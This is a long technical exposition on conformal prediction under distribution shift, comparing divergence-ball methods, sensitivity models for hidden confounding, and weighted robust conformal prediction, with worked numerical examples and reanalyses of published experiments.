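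The user can usually observe how much the inputs have shifted, even without labels. In the replication studies discussed earlier, Jin and colleagues found that the size of this shift often bounds that of the conditional shift, but only when they measured both in standard deviations.

One measure of covariate shift is the root mean square of the changes in the inputs' averages, each divided by that input's standard deviation. The corresponding measure of conditional shift uses a model fitted to source data that predicts the quantity of interest from the inputs. It is the model's average error in the target population divided by the standard deviation of its errors in the source population. Suppose a model predicts delivery time from trip distance and parcel weight, and the average distance rises by 0.3 standard deviations and the average weight by 0.1. The covariate measure is √((0.09 + 0.01)/2),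 or about 0.22. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 7 minutes in the source population, and the conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift, the average delivery time will differ from the average prediction by at most 1.6 minutes.

Jin and colleagues built prediction intervals for the effect estimate at a new site by assuming that the ratio of the two measures lies between −1 and 1. For most hypotheses, these intervals reached the intended 95% coverage and were much narrower than the worst-case intervals. When results for other hypotheses from the same sites were available, they estimated the ratio's range from those results, and coverage was close to 95%.

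They explain the pattern with a random shift model, which divides the population into M small pieces of equal probability and multiplies each piece's probability by an independent random weight. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, in *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts*, likewise treat shifts as the sum of many small random changes. These changes favour no direction, so the averages of different quantities move by similar numbers of standard deviations. The size of the shift in observed inputs therefore indicates how far unobserved quantities are likely to move.

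A random shift can have a large divergence but little effect on coverage. Suppose there are M = 100 pieces, and their weights have a standard deviation equal to their mean. The chi-square divergence is about 0.5, and the worst shift of that size lowers coverage from 90% to 60%. Under the random model, the changes in different pieces largely cancel, so coverage changes with a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points. (Jin and colleagues define the strength of the perturbation as the second moment of the weights, but it should be the variance, since constant weights cause no shift.) If the random model is right, even a perfectly estimated chi-square radius makes the sets far too wide.

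The random model does not fit deliberate changes, such as recruiting a different kind of participant. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) allows for such cases by combining a systematic shift in some inputs with random changes in everything else. Its diagnostic flags an input as systematically shifted if the input's average moves further than expected from random changes and sampling error. Once the data are reweighted for the flagged inputs, the remaining inputs should show only random changes. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) applies the random weights to the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and recommends diagnostics to check whether real data fit the model. Without labels, the user can check only the inputs.

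## Tests on tabular and image data

In 2020, Cauchois and colleagues tested their method on tabular, synthetic and image data. They used random forests and a ResNet-50 (an image-recognition network published in 2016), so the coverage figures may not carry over to current models. They fixed the radius of the f-divergence ball in advance only in the tabular tests. In the synthetic and image tests, they set the threshold by searching for badly covered regions, so those experiments test the search more than the ball.

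### Tabular data with a fixed radius

The tabular tests use nine regression datasets from the public UCI repository. Ordinary 95% intervals often covered too few outcomes on these datasets after the tilt described earlier. Cauchois and colleagues repeated that experiment with a chi-square radius of 0.01, again using random forests and 50 random splits. By their formula, this radius raises the quantile level from 95% to 97.3%, which makes the intervals about 13% wider if the signed errors are normally distributed and about 20% wider if the absolute errors are exponentially distributed.

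They chose a radius of 0.01 because it is roughly the median divergence between the original and tilted test data across all data sets and tilts. A user who does not know the future shift could not choose the radius this way. A divergence of 0.01 is also a small shift. If the inputs are normally distributed along the tilted direction, it moves their mean by 0.14 standard deviations.

With this radius, average coverage was consistently above 95% on five data sets where ordinary intervals had fallen short. For each data set, the table gives the divergence that the paper reports and the coverage that Theorem 1 guarantees at that divergence for a large calibration sample. The paper does not specify the tilt used for these divergences.

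| Data set | Reported divergence | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Delta ailerons | 0.02 | 94.0% |
| Abalone | 0.03 | 93.3% |
| Kinematics | 0.04 | 92.7% |
| Puma | 0.05 | 92.2% |
| Airfoil | 3.65 | 53.5% |

All five divergences are larger than the radius, so the sets did better than the theorem guarantees. The other four data sets had divergences above the expected range, and of these Cauchois and colleagues name only ailerons as still covered. Results for KL were similar, as expected, because a KL radius of 0.01 gives a level of 97.5%.

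Airfoil is unusual because its divergence, 3.65, is 365 times the radius. At a level of 97.3%, a divergence that large could lower coverage by up to 44 percentage points, but average coverage fell by at most 2.3. By the covariance formula given earlier, the correlation between the likelihood ratio and being covered was therefore no stronger than −0.05, so the tilt put little extra weight on inputs with large errors.

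The bound of 53.5% is correct for the worst shift of that size, but it is nearly useless for predicting coverage under this one. The result does not show that a radius of 0.01 protects against shifts with a divergence of 3.65. In an experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues, a different tilt of the airfoil data lowered the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals to 82%. The measured coverage is also noisy, because after a tilt with a divergence of 3.65, the 1,503 airfoil measurements carry about as much information as 180 equally weighted ones. Even the average over 50 splits could be wrong by one or two percentage points.

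### Synthetic data with a wrong model

The synthetic experiment shows how a shift interacts with errors in the model. The outcome is y = xᵀθ₀ + ε, where x consists of ten independent standard normal inputs and ε is standard normal noise. The model predicts xᵀθ_t instead, with

θ_t = √(1 − t²) θ₀ + t θ₁,

where θ₀ and θ₁ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The model is correct at t = 0 and increasingly wrong as t approaches 1. The score is the squared error. At test time, the mean of the first input moves from 0 to 2, and nothing else changes. Cauchois and colleagues used 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test examples, averaged over 20 runs, and set the threshold for 95% coverage with Algorithm 1, which searches slabs in random directions.

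If the model is correct, its error is ε, which has the same distribution at every input. The shift then doesn't reduce coverage, even though the chi-square divergence of the inputs is about 27. Ordinary and robust intervals both reached the target coverage. The robust ones were slightly wider because some slabs have low coverage by chance.

If the model is wrong, its error is xᵀ(θ₀ − θ_t) + ε. Part of the first term is already present in the calibration data and widens both the ordinary and robust intervals. At t = 1, the half-width of an ordinary interval is 3.39 instead of 1.96. But the shift also gives the error a non-zero mean, which is absent from the calibration data. The coverage of ordinary intervals fell substantially as t increased, whereas the robust intervals kept proper coverage over a fairly wide range of t.

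The coverage of the ordinary intervals depends on the angle between the shift and θ₀ − θ_t, the model's error. At t = 1, coverage is 95% if the two are perpendicular but only 63% if they are parallel. The search was limited to slabs containing at least a third of the data, which caps the level at 98.3%. In the parallel case, this level gives only 78% coverage, so Algorithm 1 cannot always restore the target coverage under such shifts.

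Cauchois and colleagues also observe that ordinary intervals cover less than robust ones of the same size. Two intervals of equal width around the same prediction are identical, so the difference comes from the models being compared. An ordinary interval reaches a given width only at a larger t, so the comparison pairs ordinary intervals for a worse model with robust intervals for a better one.

### New test sets for image classifiers

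The image experiments use natural shifts. Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of each of three original data sets and calibrated on the remaining 30%. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to a label. They tested on newer images collected or recovered to resemble the originals, and repeated the random split 20 times.

| Original data | New test set | Images | Target | Ordinary coverage |
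|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | QMNIST | 50,000 | 0.95 | below target |

The shortfalls on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are too large to be noise. With 2,000 test images, the standard error of coverage is about 0.7 percentage points. Repeating the split does not reduce this error, because every repetition uses the same new images. The network lost less accuracy on the new digits, so coverage should also fall less there.

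Cauchois and colleagues used half-spaces instead of slabs for the robust sets, and compared random sampling, regression and classification as ways of choosing the direction. All three gave similar coverage, which was consistently higher than that of the ordinary sets. The robust sets were not substantially larger, even on ImageNet, which has many labels that a wider set could add.

They found it notable that the three strategies agreed, since the new test sets are unlikely to differ from the old ones in the way the strategies assume. But some of this agreement follows from the method itself. If a region must contain at least a third of the data, as in the synthetic test, any choice of directions gives a level between 95% and 98.3% for a 95% target, and between 90% and 96.7% for a 90% target.

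Levels in those ranges could be enough for these shifts. Misses became 2.4 times as common on CIFAR-10.1 and twice as common on ImageNetV2. If all scores above the ordinary threshold became more common by the same factor, a level of 97.9% would restore the target on CIFAR-10.1 and 95% would on ImageNetV2.

These shifts are mild because the people who built the CIFAR and ImageNet test sets were trying to reproduce the original data. Later comparisons on census, education and survey data use populations that differ for other reasons.

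*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares five robust methods on ImageNet-C, which corrupts ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Ordinary conformal prediction failed at every level. At the two mildest levels, the most robust of the five methods kept its guarantee for all three types of corruption tested. All methods deteriorated as the severity increased, because a fixed allowance for shift eventually becomes too small. None of the five uses a KL or chi-square ball, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the method of Cauchois and colleagues.

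### A large shift during COVID-19

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied a much larger natural shift. The eight tasks are to predict details of orders in a supply-chain database, such as payment terms or shipping condition. Lee trained boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, calibrated ordinary prediction sets for 90% coverage on half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested them on later records. Lee repeated this with 50 random seeds.

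Coverage remained at 99.9% on the task of predicting the sales office. It fell to between 73% and 87% on four other tasks, and to 22%, 14% and 12% on the remaining three. For those three tasks, Lee reports Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances of 0.68 to 0.96 between the calibration and test scores.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, over all t, between the probabilities of the event S ≤ t under two distributions. Total variation is the largest difference over all events, so it is at least as large. A total variation ball that contains these shifts therefore has a radius of at least 0.68. Even a threshold above every possible calibration score then has a guaranteed coverage of only 1 − 0.68, or 32%, and only 4% for a distance of 0.96. To guarantee 90% coverage, the user has to include every label in the prediction set.

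Much smaller shifts make total variation balls useless. The total variation distance is at least as large as the loss of coverage at the ordinary threshold, because that loss is one of the gaps between the two distribution functions. If coverage falls by α or more, so that the miss rate at least doubles, any total variation ball that contains the shift gives only trivial sets. This happened on six of Lee's eight tasks, on CIFAR-10.1 and, allowing for rounding, on ImageNetV2.

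The two-coin argument also shows that a loss of coverage implies a minimum chi-square divergence, though the true divergence can be larger. The last column of the next table gives the level required for a ball whose radius is that minimum.

| Test | Coverage before and after | Minimum total variation | Minimum chi-square | Level for the chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, target 95% | 0.950, 0.880 | 0.070 | 0.052 | 98.7% |
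| ImageNetV2, target 90% | 0.900, 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.056 | 96.3% |
| Plant, target 90% | 0.920, 0.814 | 0.106 | 0.076 | 96.8% |
| Payment terms, target 90% | 0.908, 0.137 | 0.771 | 3.56 | 99.86% |

The plant task, one of the four with a moderate loss, requires about the same chi-square level as ImageNetV2. For payment terms, a chi-square ball of the minimum radius needs about 730 calibration scores to give a threshold below the maximum, and Lee had 35,737. A KL ball of the minimum radius, 1.67, would need more than 400 million. But a user could calculate these radii only after seeing the test outcomes, and a level of 99.86% may well put most labels in the set.

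The results of adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the level as test outcomes arrive, suggest how large the sets would have to be for useful coverage. It recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but its sets on the sales-group task then contained 74 to 89% of the 459 possible labels. The models for the sales-group and shipping-condition tasks relied mainly on the sales document number, and only about 2% of those numbers appeared in both the training and the test data. When a model has never seen the number it mainly relies on, it loses information that a higher threshold cannot replace.

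As with the airfoil data, the size of the shift in the inputs was a poor predictor of the loss of coverage. Standard tests detected a shift on all eight tasks, and a classifier could tell the periods apart almost perfectly each time, even for the sales-office task, which lost almost no coverage. The correlation between these measures and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. Lee found that the share of the model's total feature importance belonging to its most important feature was a better predictor. Across 16 tasks in nine domains, its rank correlation with the loss was 0.85, although it worked poorly for random forests and neural networks.

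Shifts as large as the one in 2020 are probably uncommon in this database. When Lee repeated the analysis with records from 2018 and 2019, the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller, though the models' training period also differed.

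## Reweighting the inputs and bounding only the conditional shift, 2021 to 2025

A doctor may want to use hospital records of treated patients to predict how an untreated patient would fare with the same drug. The treated patients are then the calibration data, and they may differ from the untreated ones in ways that nobody recorded. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) gives the example of a drug that doctors prescribe only to patients who arrive in critical condition, without documenting that condition. Treated patients then survive for less time than the whole population would with the drug.

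Work on this problem, called hidden confounding, led to a different use of divergence balls. The user reweights the calibration data to account for the change in the inputs and puts a ball only around the distribution of Y given X.

### Treatment as a distribution shift

Let Y(1) be the outcome a patient has, or would have, with treatment. The propensity score e(x) is the share of patients with recorded inputs x who receive treatment. If treatment depends only on those inputs, Y(1) given X has the same distribution in treated and untreated patients, and the groups differ only by a covariate shift. The likelihood ratio is proportional to (1 − e(x))/e(x) if the target is the untreated patients and to 1/e(x) if it is all patients. For example, if 20% of patients with inputs x are treated, there are four untreated patients for each treated one, so a treated patient with these inputs gets a weight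 of 4 when the target is the untreated patients. Lei and Candès used these weights in 2020.

A hidden confounder U, such as the patient's condition on arrival, adds a conditional shift. Its size cannot be measured, because no one observes Y(1) for an untreated patient. Statisticians therefore carry out a sensitivity analysis, in which they assume a maximum strength of confounding, compute the prediction set, and repeat for other strengths.

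### A bound at every point

Jin, Ren and Candès measured this strength with the marginal sensitivity model. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) independently did the same in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*. The model assumes that learning U, in addition to x, changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. For patients with an even chance of treatment given x, Γ = 2 means the probability given both x and U lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

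By Bayes' rule, the odds of treatment given x and u, divided by the odds given x alone, equal the density of U among the treated divided by its density among the untreated, both at input x. This ratio is therefore also between 1/Γ and Γ. Given x and u, the outcome Y(1) does not depend on T. Its distribution in each group is then an average over the same outcome distributions, with weights that differ between groups by at most a factor of Γ. It follows that

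1/Γ ≤ (density of Y(1) given x among the untreated) / (density of Y(1) given x among the treated) ≤ Γ.

Suppose for the moment that the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, and a threshold has coverage β among the treated. The shift can make misses at most Γ times as common, so the miss rate among the untreated is at most Γ(1 − β). To keep this at or below α, the user needs

β ≥ 1 − α/Γ.

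With α = 0.1 and Γ = 2, the level is 0.95, and no lower level is safe. A likelihood ratio of 2 for scores above the threshold and 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for the others respects the bound and raises the miss rate from 5% to exactly 10%. If the target coverage is below 50%, the other side of the bound can allow a lower level. For 90% target coverage, a KL ball of radius 0.021 also gives a level of 0.95.

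The input distributions usually differ, so the range of the full data's likelihood ratio depends on x. For untreated patients, the ratio lies between 1/Γ and Γ times the covariate weight. The two papers use equivalent algorithms. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm gives every calibration score at or below the threshold its smallest allowed weight, and gives every higher score and the new example their largest. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the small weights make up at least 1 − α of the total.

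This algorithm is more conservative than the formula above. If e(x) is constant, the weights are ½ and 2, and the threshold level β must satisfy ½β/(½β + 2(1 − β)) ≥ 0.9, which gives β = 36/37, or 0.973. At that level the weights average 0.54, although a likelihood ratio must average 1. Yin and colleagues make the method less conservative by requiring the weights to reproduce known averages of functions of the inputs. Requiring an average of 1 here would bring the level back to about 0.95. A second procedure by Jin, Ren and Candès uses the average of 1 directly and guarantees coverage for most individual calibration samples. They prove that its sets cannot be made smaller for certain classes of problems.

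If the target is the whole population, the shift is smaller because the target includes the treated patients. When half of the patients at every x are treated, the likelihood ratio for Γ = 2 is between 0.75 and 1.5, and a level of 1 − 0.1/1.5, or 93.3%, is enough for 90% coverage.

Predicting the effect of the drug on one person, Y(1) − Y(0), requires intervals for both outcomes if neither is known. The user can build each interval with 95% coverage and subtract them to get 90% coverage for the difference. With Γ = 2, each interval needs a level of 97.5% to reach 95% coverage.

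Jin, Ren and Candès summarise the evidence for each person with a Γ-value, which is the smallest Γ at which the interval for the effect includes zero. They computed these values for students in a study of a mindset intervention, using intervals with 90% coverage. About 20% of students had a Γ-value above 1.05 and 7.2% had one above 2, so for most students even slight confounding could explain away the apparent benefit.

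To help users choose Γ, Yin and colleagues leave out one recorded input at a time and compute how much this changes each person's odds of treatment. If leaving out blood pressure changes the odds by at most a factor of 1.5, then Γ = 2 allows for a hidden confounder that affects treatment more strongly than blood pressure does. This gives a sense of scale but no upper limit, since a hidden confounder could affect treatment more strongly than any recorded input does.

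### A bound on average

Γ depends on the most extreme patients, however few there are. Suppose doctors usually withhold the drug from people with an unrecorded condition, so that among patients with the same recorded inputs, 1 in 1,000 treated patients and 20 in 1,000 untreated ones have it. Γ must then be at least 20, and the level rises to 99.5%. But the condition can raise the miss rate by at most 1.9 percentage points, the difference between its two frequencies.

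Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, proposed a bound on the average strength of confounding, which takes into account how often each strength occurs. They apply f to the factor by which U changes the odds of treatment and average the result over the patients with inputs x. The average must be at most ρ. By the same use of Bayes' rule as before, this means that

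D_f(U given x, untreated ‖ U given x, treated) ≤ ρ,

and likewise with the groups swapped. Since Y(1) depends on the group only through U once x is fixed, the data-processing inequality gives the same limit for the distributions of Y(1) given x. The unrecorded condition has a KL divergence of 0.041, for which the inflated level is 96.4% instead of 99.5%.

Neither model is always less demanding than the other. An average bound allows likelihood ratios far above 2 on rare outcomes, which Γ = 2 excludes. But Γ = 2 allows a ratio of 2 on a third of the treated patients and ½ on the rest, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.23, which any smaller KL bound would exclude.

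### The argument for splitting the shift

Ai and Ren noticed that the f-sensitivity model is one case of a more general problem. Users can measure covariate shift by comparing calibration inputs with target inputs, but they can't measure conditional shift without outcomes from the target population. The method of Cauchois and colleagues treats both shifts as unknown and protects against the worst change in either. Jin, Ren and Candès had similarly noted in 2021 that a large but known change in the inputs would force the user of a joint ball to choose a large radius.

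The KL divergence shows the cost exactly, because it splits into two terms:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q_X‖P_X) + average over target inputs of D(Q_{Y|X}‖P_{Y|X}).

A user who sets the ball's radius from the divergence of the full data has to include the shift in the inputs, even if it is known. Ai and Ren remove the input shift with weights, so the ball only has to contain the conditional shift.

Suppose the courier firm's signed errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes in the city and 10 in the country. The share of country deliveries rises from 10% to 50%, and the firm also wants protection against a conditional chi-square shift of 0.05 at every address. With many calibration deliveries, the margins on each side of the estimate are as follows.

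| Method | Change in addresses | Conditional shift | Quantile level | Margin (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | ignored | ignored | 90% | 9.0 |
| Reweighting only | weights | ignored | 90% | 13.1 |
| Reweighting plus conditional ball | weights | ball, ρ = 0.05 | 96.1% | 17.7 |
| One joint ball | ball | ball, ρ = 1.03 | 99.6% | 20.1 |

The joint ball needs a radius of 1.03, the chi-square divergence of the two shifts together. Its margin is 14% larger than the third method's, although both protect against the same combination of shifts. The difference is moderate here because only one input changes.

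### Weighted robust conformal prediction

Ai and Ren call the third method in the table weighted robust conformal prediction, or WRCP. It combines the weighted threshold of Tibshirani and colleagues with the inflated level:

1. Choose f and a radius ρ for the distribution of Y given X, and compute the inflated level g⁻¹(1 − α).
2. Estimate the likelihood ratio w of the inputs and weight the calibration scores, as in weighted conformal prediction.
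3. Take the quantile of the weighted scores at level g⁻¹(1 − α) instead of 1 − α, and include every y whose score is at most that threshold.

If ρ = 0, this is ordinary reweighting. If w = 1 everywhere, it is the method of Cauchois and colleagues.

For hidden confounding, w is 1/e(x) when the target is the whole population. (In the general formula in Ai and Ren's appendix, the sum over calibration examples runs over the target group. It should run over the group whose outcomes the user observed.)

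### Why coverage holds

Assume w is known exactly. Fix the calibration data and a new input x, which also fixes the prediction set at x. Let p(x) be the probability that this set contains Y when Y follows the calibration distribution given x, and let q(x) be the same probability under the target distribution given x.

First, apply the data-processing inequality at this x. Recording only whether the set contains Y turns the two conditional distributions into coins with probabilities p(x) and q(x). Their divergence is at most ρ, so by the definition of g,

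q(x) ≥ g(p(x)).

Next, average over the target inputs and the calibration data. Since g is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

coverage = E[q(X)] ≥ E[g(p(X))] ≥ g(E[p(X)]).

The last average, E[p(X)], is the coverage of the set when the inputs have shifted but Y given X has not. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees that it is at least the target level, here g⁻¹(1 − α). Because g never decreases, coverage when both have shifted is at least g(g⁻¹(1 − α)). This is at least 1 − α whenever g(1) ≥ 1 − α, the condition discussed earlier.

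The step that uses Jensen's inequality is exact if p(x) is the same at every input. If p(x) varies, worst-case coverage is higher than the guarantee. With a chi-square radius of 0.05 and a 90% target, p(x) must average 96.1%. Suppose it is 100% at half of the inputs and 92.2% at the other half. The conditional shift cannot lower coverage at the first half, but it can lower coverage at the second to 83.7%. Overall coverage is then at least 91.9%.

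### The debiased version

Errors in the estimated weights lower the guaranteed coverage, and they tend to be large when there are many inputs. For this case Ai and Ren propose a second method, D-WRCP, in which a model of the scores corrects for errors in the weights. The model m̂(x; t) estimates the probability that the score is at most t at input x, under the calibration distribution. For each threshold t, the method estimates the coverage after the covariate shift as

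p̂(t) = weighted average over calibration data of [1{Sᵢ ≤ t} − m̂(Xᵢ; t)] + plain average over target inputs of m̂(X; t).

The second term is the model's prediction for the target population. The first term uses the calibration data to correct the model's errors.

If a threshold has true coverage of 95% in the city and 75% in the country, and half of the target population is in the country, coverage after the covariate shift is 85%. Suppose the model estimates 80% coverage in the country, and the estimated weights put only 40% of the total on country deliveries.

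- The weights alone give 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87%.
- The model alone gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 87.5%.
- The combined estimate is 87.5% + 0.4 × (75% − 80%) = 85.5%.

The remaining error of 0.5 points is the product of the weights' error (0.10) and the model's error (0.05). If either were exact, the estimate would be too. Statisticians call this double robustness.

Sampling noise and estimation error can make p̂(t) fall as t rises, which true coverage never does. D-WRCP therefore takes the smallest threshold at which p̂ reaches the inflated level and stays at or above it from there on. Under this rule, the model has to be accurate only for thresholds near the final one.

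Theorem 3 of Ai and Ren bounds the loss of coverage by the slope of g times the sum of two terms. One is twice the product of the errors. The other accounts for sampling noise and is

√(16 w²_max/n + 2/m),

where n is the number of calibration scores, m is the number of target inputs in the average, and w_max is the largest estimated weight relative to the average weight. WRCP has no such term. Even if all weights are equal, so that w_max = 1, the term is 0.13 for n = m = 1,000. For a KL radius of 0.01 and a 90% target, the slope of g is about 1.25, so this term lowers the guaranteed coverage by about 17 percentage points. If the largest weight is five times the average, it takes about 4 million calibration scores to bring the term down to 0.01. The double robustness is thus a statement about large samples. With a few thousand examples, the case for D-WRCP depends on how it performs in experiments.

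### The simulation

Ai and Ren's main simulation has 50 independent standard normal inputs. The outcome is a linear function of ten of them plus standard normal noise. At test time, the mean of the first input rises by η and the mean of the second falls by η, with η equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8. The distribution of Y given X also changes. Errors smaller than 1.86 in absolute value become 0.96 times as common, and larger ones become 1.59 times as common. The KL divergence of this conditional shift is ρ* = 0.01.

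Each of the 100 runs used 2,000 labelled examples and 2,000 target examples. Half of the labelled examples were used to fit a lasso regression (a linear model that sets weak coefficients to zero), and the other half were used for calibration. A random forest estimated the weights. The target coverage was 90%, and the radius ranged from 0.005 to 0.025.

Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell short of 90% coverage. WRCP and D-WRCP had almost exactly 90% at ρ = 0.01 and stayed close to it at larger radii. The joint ball covered far too much and often gave infinite intervals.

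The near-exact coverage follows from the design of the simulation. For a KL radius of 0.01 and a 90% target, the inflated level is 93.7%. If the fitted model is accurate, the errors are standard normal, and 93.7% of them are smaller than 1.86 in absolute value. The worst distribution in the ball multiplies the probability of errors below this threshold by 0.90/0.937 = 0.96 and that of larger errors by 0.10/0.063 = 1.59. Ai and Ren chose these same factors, up to rounding, so their conditional shift is the worst case in the ball at the threshold that WRCP uses when ρ = ρ*.

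This is a good test of whether the guarantee holds in the worst case, but it gives little information about how wide the sets would be under an ordinary shift of the same size. It also explains why the results at other radii looked good. With an accurate model, coverage would be about 89% at ρ = 0.005 and 92.7% at ρ = 0.025, and the intervals at the larger radius would be only 7% wider than at ρ = 0.01.

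Further simulations varied one element at a time. When only the inputs shifted, weighted conformal prediction was enough and WRCP covered slightly too much. Replacing the linear function with a nonlinear one changed little. Ai and Ren also ran WRCP with three divergences and describe the effect of this choice as mild. At a common radius of 0.01, the calibration levels are 93.7% for KL, 92.6% for f(t) = (t − 1)² and 91.0% for total variation. The balls for the last two divergences are too small to contain this shift, which has a divergence of 0.023 under (t − 1)² and a total variation distance of 0.037. With an accurate model, total variation at that radius would give about 87% coverage.

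### Why the joint ball gave infinite intervals

For the joint ball, Ai and Ren set the radius to ρ plus an estimate of the KL divergence of the inputs. The true divergence of the inputs is η², since each of the two shifted means contributes η²/2. With ρ = 0.01, the exact radii have these consequences:

| η | Divergence of the inputs | Joint radius | Inflated level | Calibration scores for a finite set |
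|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 94.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 99.70% | 338 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 99.994% | about 17,200 |

With 1,000 calibration scores, the threshold is finite only for radii up to about 0.37. The correct radius exceeds this limit at the largest shift, so the intervals are infinite. At the middle shift, the correct radius gives finite intervals, but overestimating the divergence by 0.11 would make them infinite. In the simulation where only the conditional distribution shifted, the correct joint radius was ρ, but the joint ball was still overly conservative because the estimated divergence of the inputs was too high.

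This comparison disadvantages the joint ball in another way. If the model is accurate, the size of its error does not depend on the inputs, so shifting the inputs does not change the score distribution. The divergence of the scores is therefore 0.01 at all three values of η. A ball of that radius around the score distribution would, without weights, give the same 93.7% level and protection as WRCP. At η = 0.8, exact weights reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 280 without improving coverage.

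A user who could bound the shift in the scores would therefore avoid the infinite intervals. But that is difficult without outcomes from the target population, whereas the user can at least estimate the divergence of the inputs. WRCP is most useful when the scores do depend on the inputs, as in the example with city and country deliveries.

### Three data sets, and a fourth

Ai and Ren also tested the methods on real data, using KL balls, a coverage target of 80% and 100 random splits. The first three studies used radii up to 0.04, which raises the calibration level from 80% to at most 89.6%.

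The first study uses data based on the National Study of Learning Mindsets, in which some students received an intervention meant to instil a growth mindset. The data include 3,384 students who received the intervention and 7,007 who did not, and the task is to predict how the second group would have done with it. Those outcomes do not exist, so Ai and Ren generated outcomes from a model fitted to the data. They then created hidden confounding by deleting two of the ten inputs. The generated outcomes make coverage measurable, but the strength of the confounding comes from the study's design.

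In the second experiment, a model trained on census data from New York predicts whether people in South Dakota earn at least $50,000 a year. The model uses 76 input variables after coding the categories, and each run uses 2,000 people from each state. A prediction set can contain one answer or both, and a set with both always covers the true answer. Excess protection therefore gives more people the uninformative answer "either".

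The third study concerns COVID-19 headlines. Researchers had asked 856 people how willing they were to share them and tested whether a prompt to think about accuracy changed their answers. A replication with 1,583 people found a much smaller effect. Ai and Ren calibrated on the original participants and predicted the ratings in the replication. After they removed incomplete records, 811 original participants remained, with about 405 available for calibration. With so few, a joint KL ball gives infinite intervals once its radius exceeds about 0.70.

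In all three studies, ordinary conformal prediction covered less than the 80% target, the joint ball covered far more with much larger sets, and WRCP and D-WRCP were close to the target over a wide range of radii. Weighting alone also fell short in all three, although it came closer than ordinary conformal prediction in the income and headline studies. This shortfall is the best evidence for including a conditional ball, since it must come from conditional shift or from errors in the weights. The experiments cannot separate these two causes.

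In a fourth study, a neural network predicts the wealth of an area from satellite images, with 500 training and 200 test examples. WRCP again reached the target without the excess of the joint ball, but at radii from 0.10 to 0.18, which correspond to levels from 93.5% to 96.1%. The smallest of these radii is two and a half times the largest in the other studies. A user with only the images could not have known that this problem required a larger radius.

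### What the method requires

WRCP needs a batch of inputs from the target population. The courier firm can get one by waiting for the first orders in a new city, but it can't publish its intervals before then. If the population changes again, the firm has to estimate the weights again.

The weights must also exist and be reasonably accurate, and a few large ones must not dominate. In medicine, large weights can dominate if doctors almost never treat a certain type of patient. With e(x) = 0.01, a treated patient of this type stands for 99 untreated ones. For this reason, Yin and colleagues assume that e(x) stays away from 0 and 1.

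The third requirement is a bound on the conditional shift. Ai and Ren's theorem assumes that the divergence is at most ρ at almost every input. Suppose road works affect 2% of the courier firm's future deliveries, with a KL divergence of 0.5 at those addresses and no change elsewhere. Taken literally, the theorem requires ρ = 0.5, which in turn requires a level of 99.97% and more than 3,800 calibration deliveries.

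The proof also works under a weaker assumption, that the divergence is at most ρ on average over the target inputs. This is because g is convex in the radius and the level together, by a lemma in Ai and Ren's appendix adapted from Cauchois and colleagues, so Jensen's inequality applies to both at once. In the road works example this average is 0.01, so a level of 93.7% is enough to guarantee 90% coverage over all deliveries together. Coverage at the affected addresses could still drop to about 59%.

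The same argument helps with hidden confounding when the target is the whole population. At each x, only the untreated share 1 − e(x) of that population has a shifted outcome distribution, so the divergence from the treated is at most (1 − e(x))ρ. Averaged over the population, this bound is ρ times the overall share of untreated patients. If half of all patients are untreated and ρ = 0.02, a ball of radius 0.01 is enough, and the level needed for 90% coverage falls from 94.9% to 93.7%.

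### When one ball is still the better choice

A single ball around the score distribution is still better when the user must fix the threshold before seeing any target inputs, for example to certify a product for markets it has not yet entered. It is also better when the target has new kinds of input but the model's errors on them are not much larger than before, as with the addresses in the new town discussed earlier.

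Another such case is a model whose errors hardly depend on the inputs. The user can partly check this by testing whether the scores vary with the inputs in the calibration data. Finally, a user who has measured how far the scores moved in past shifts can choose a radius for the scores directly. That radius already accounts for both kinds of shift, which may partly cancel, for instance if a firm takes on longer trips just as a new motorway makes them more predictable.

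A user can reweight for a summary of the input, such as the type of address, instead of the full input. The proof of WRCP still works, provided the ball bounds the shift of the scores given that summary. The courier firm could reweight for the share of country deliveries, which it can estimate well, and enlarge the ball slightly to cover all other changes in the inputs.

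## Other neighbourhoods, 2023 to 2026

An f-divergence compares the probabilities of scores under two distributions and ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose the courier firm's calibration errors are all exactly 5 minutes and its test errors are all 5.01 minutes. A score of 5.01 has zero probability under the calibration distribution, so the KL and chi-square divergences are infinite and the total variation distance is 1, just as they would be if the test errors were five hours. A KL or chi-square ball of any finite radius around this calibration distribution contains only that distribution, because every other distribution gives some probability to new values. The robust threshold therefore stays at 5 minutes and coverage falls from 100% to zero, although adding 0.01 minutes to the threshold would have covered every test error.

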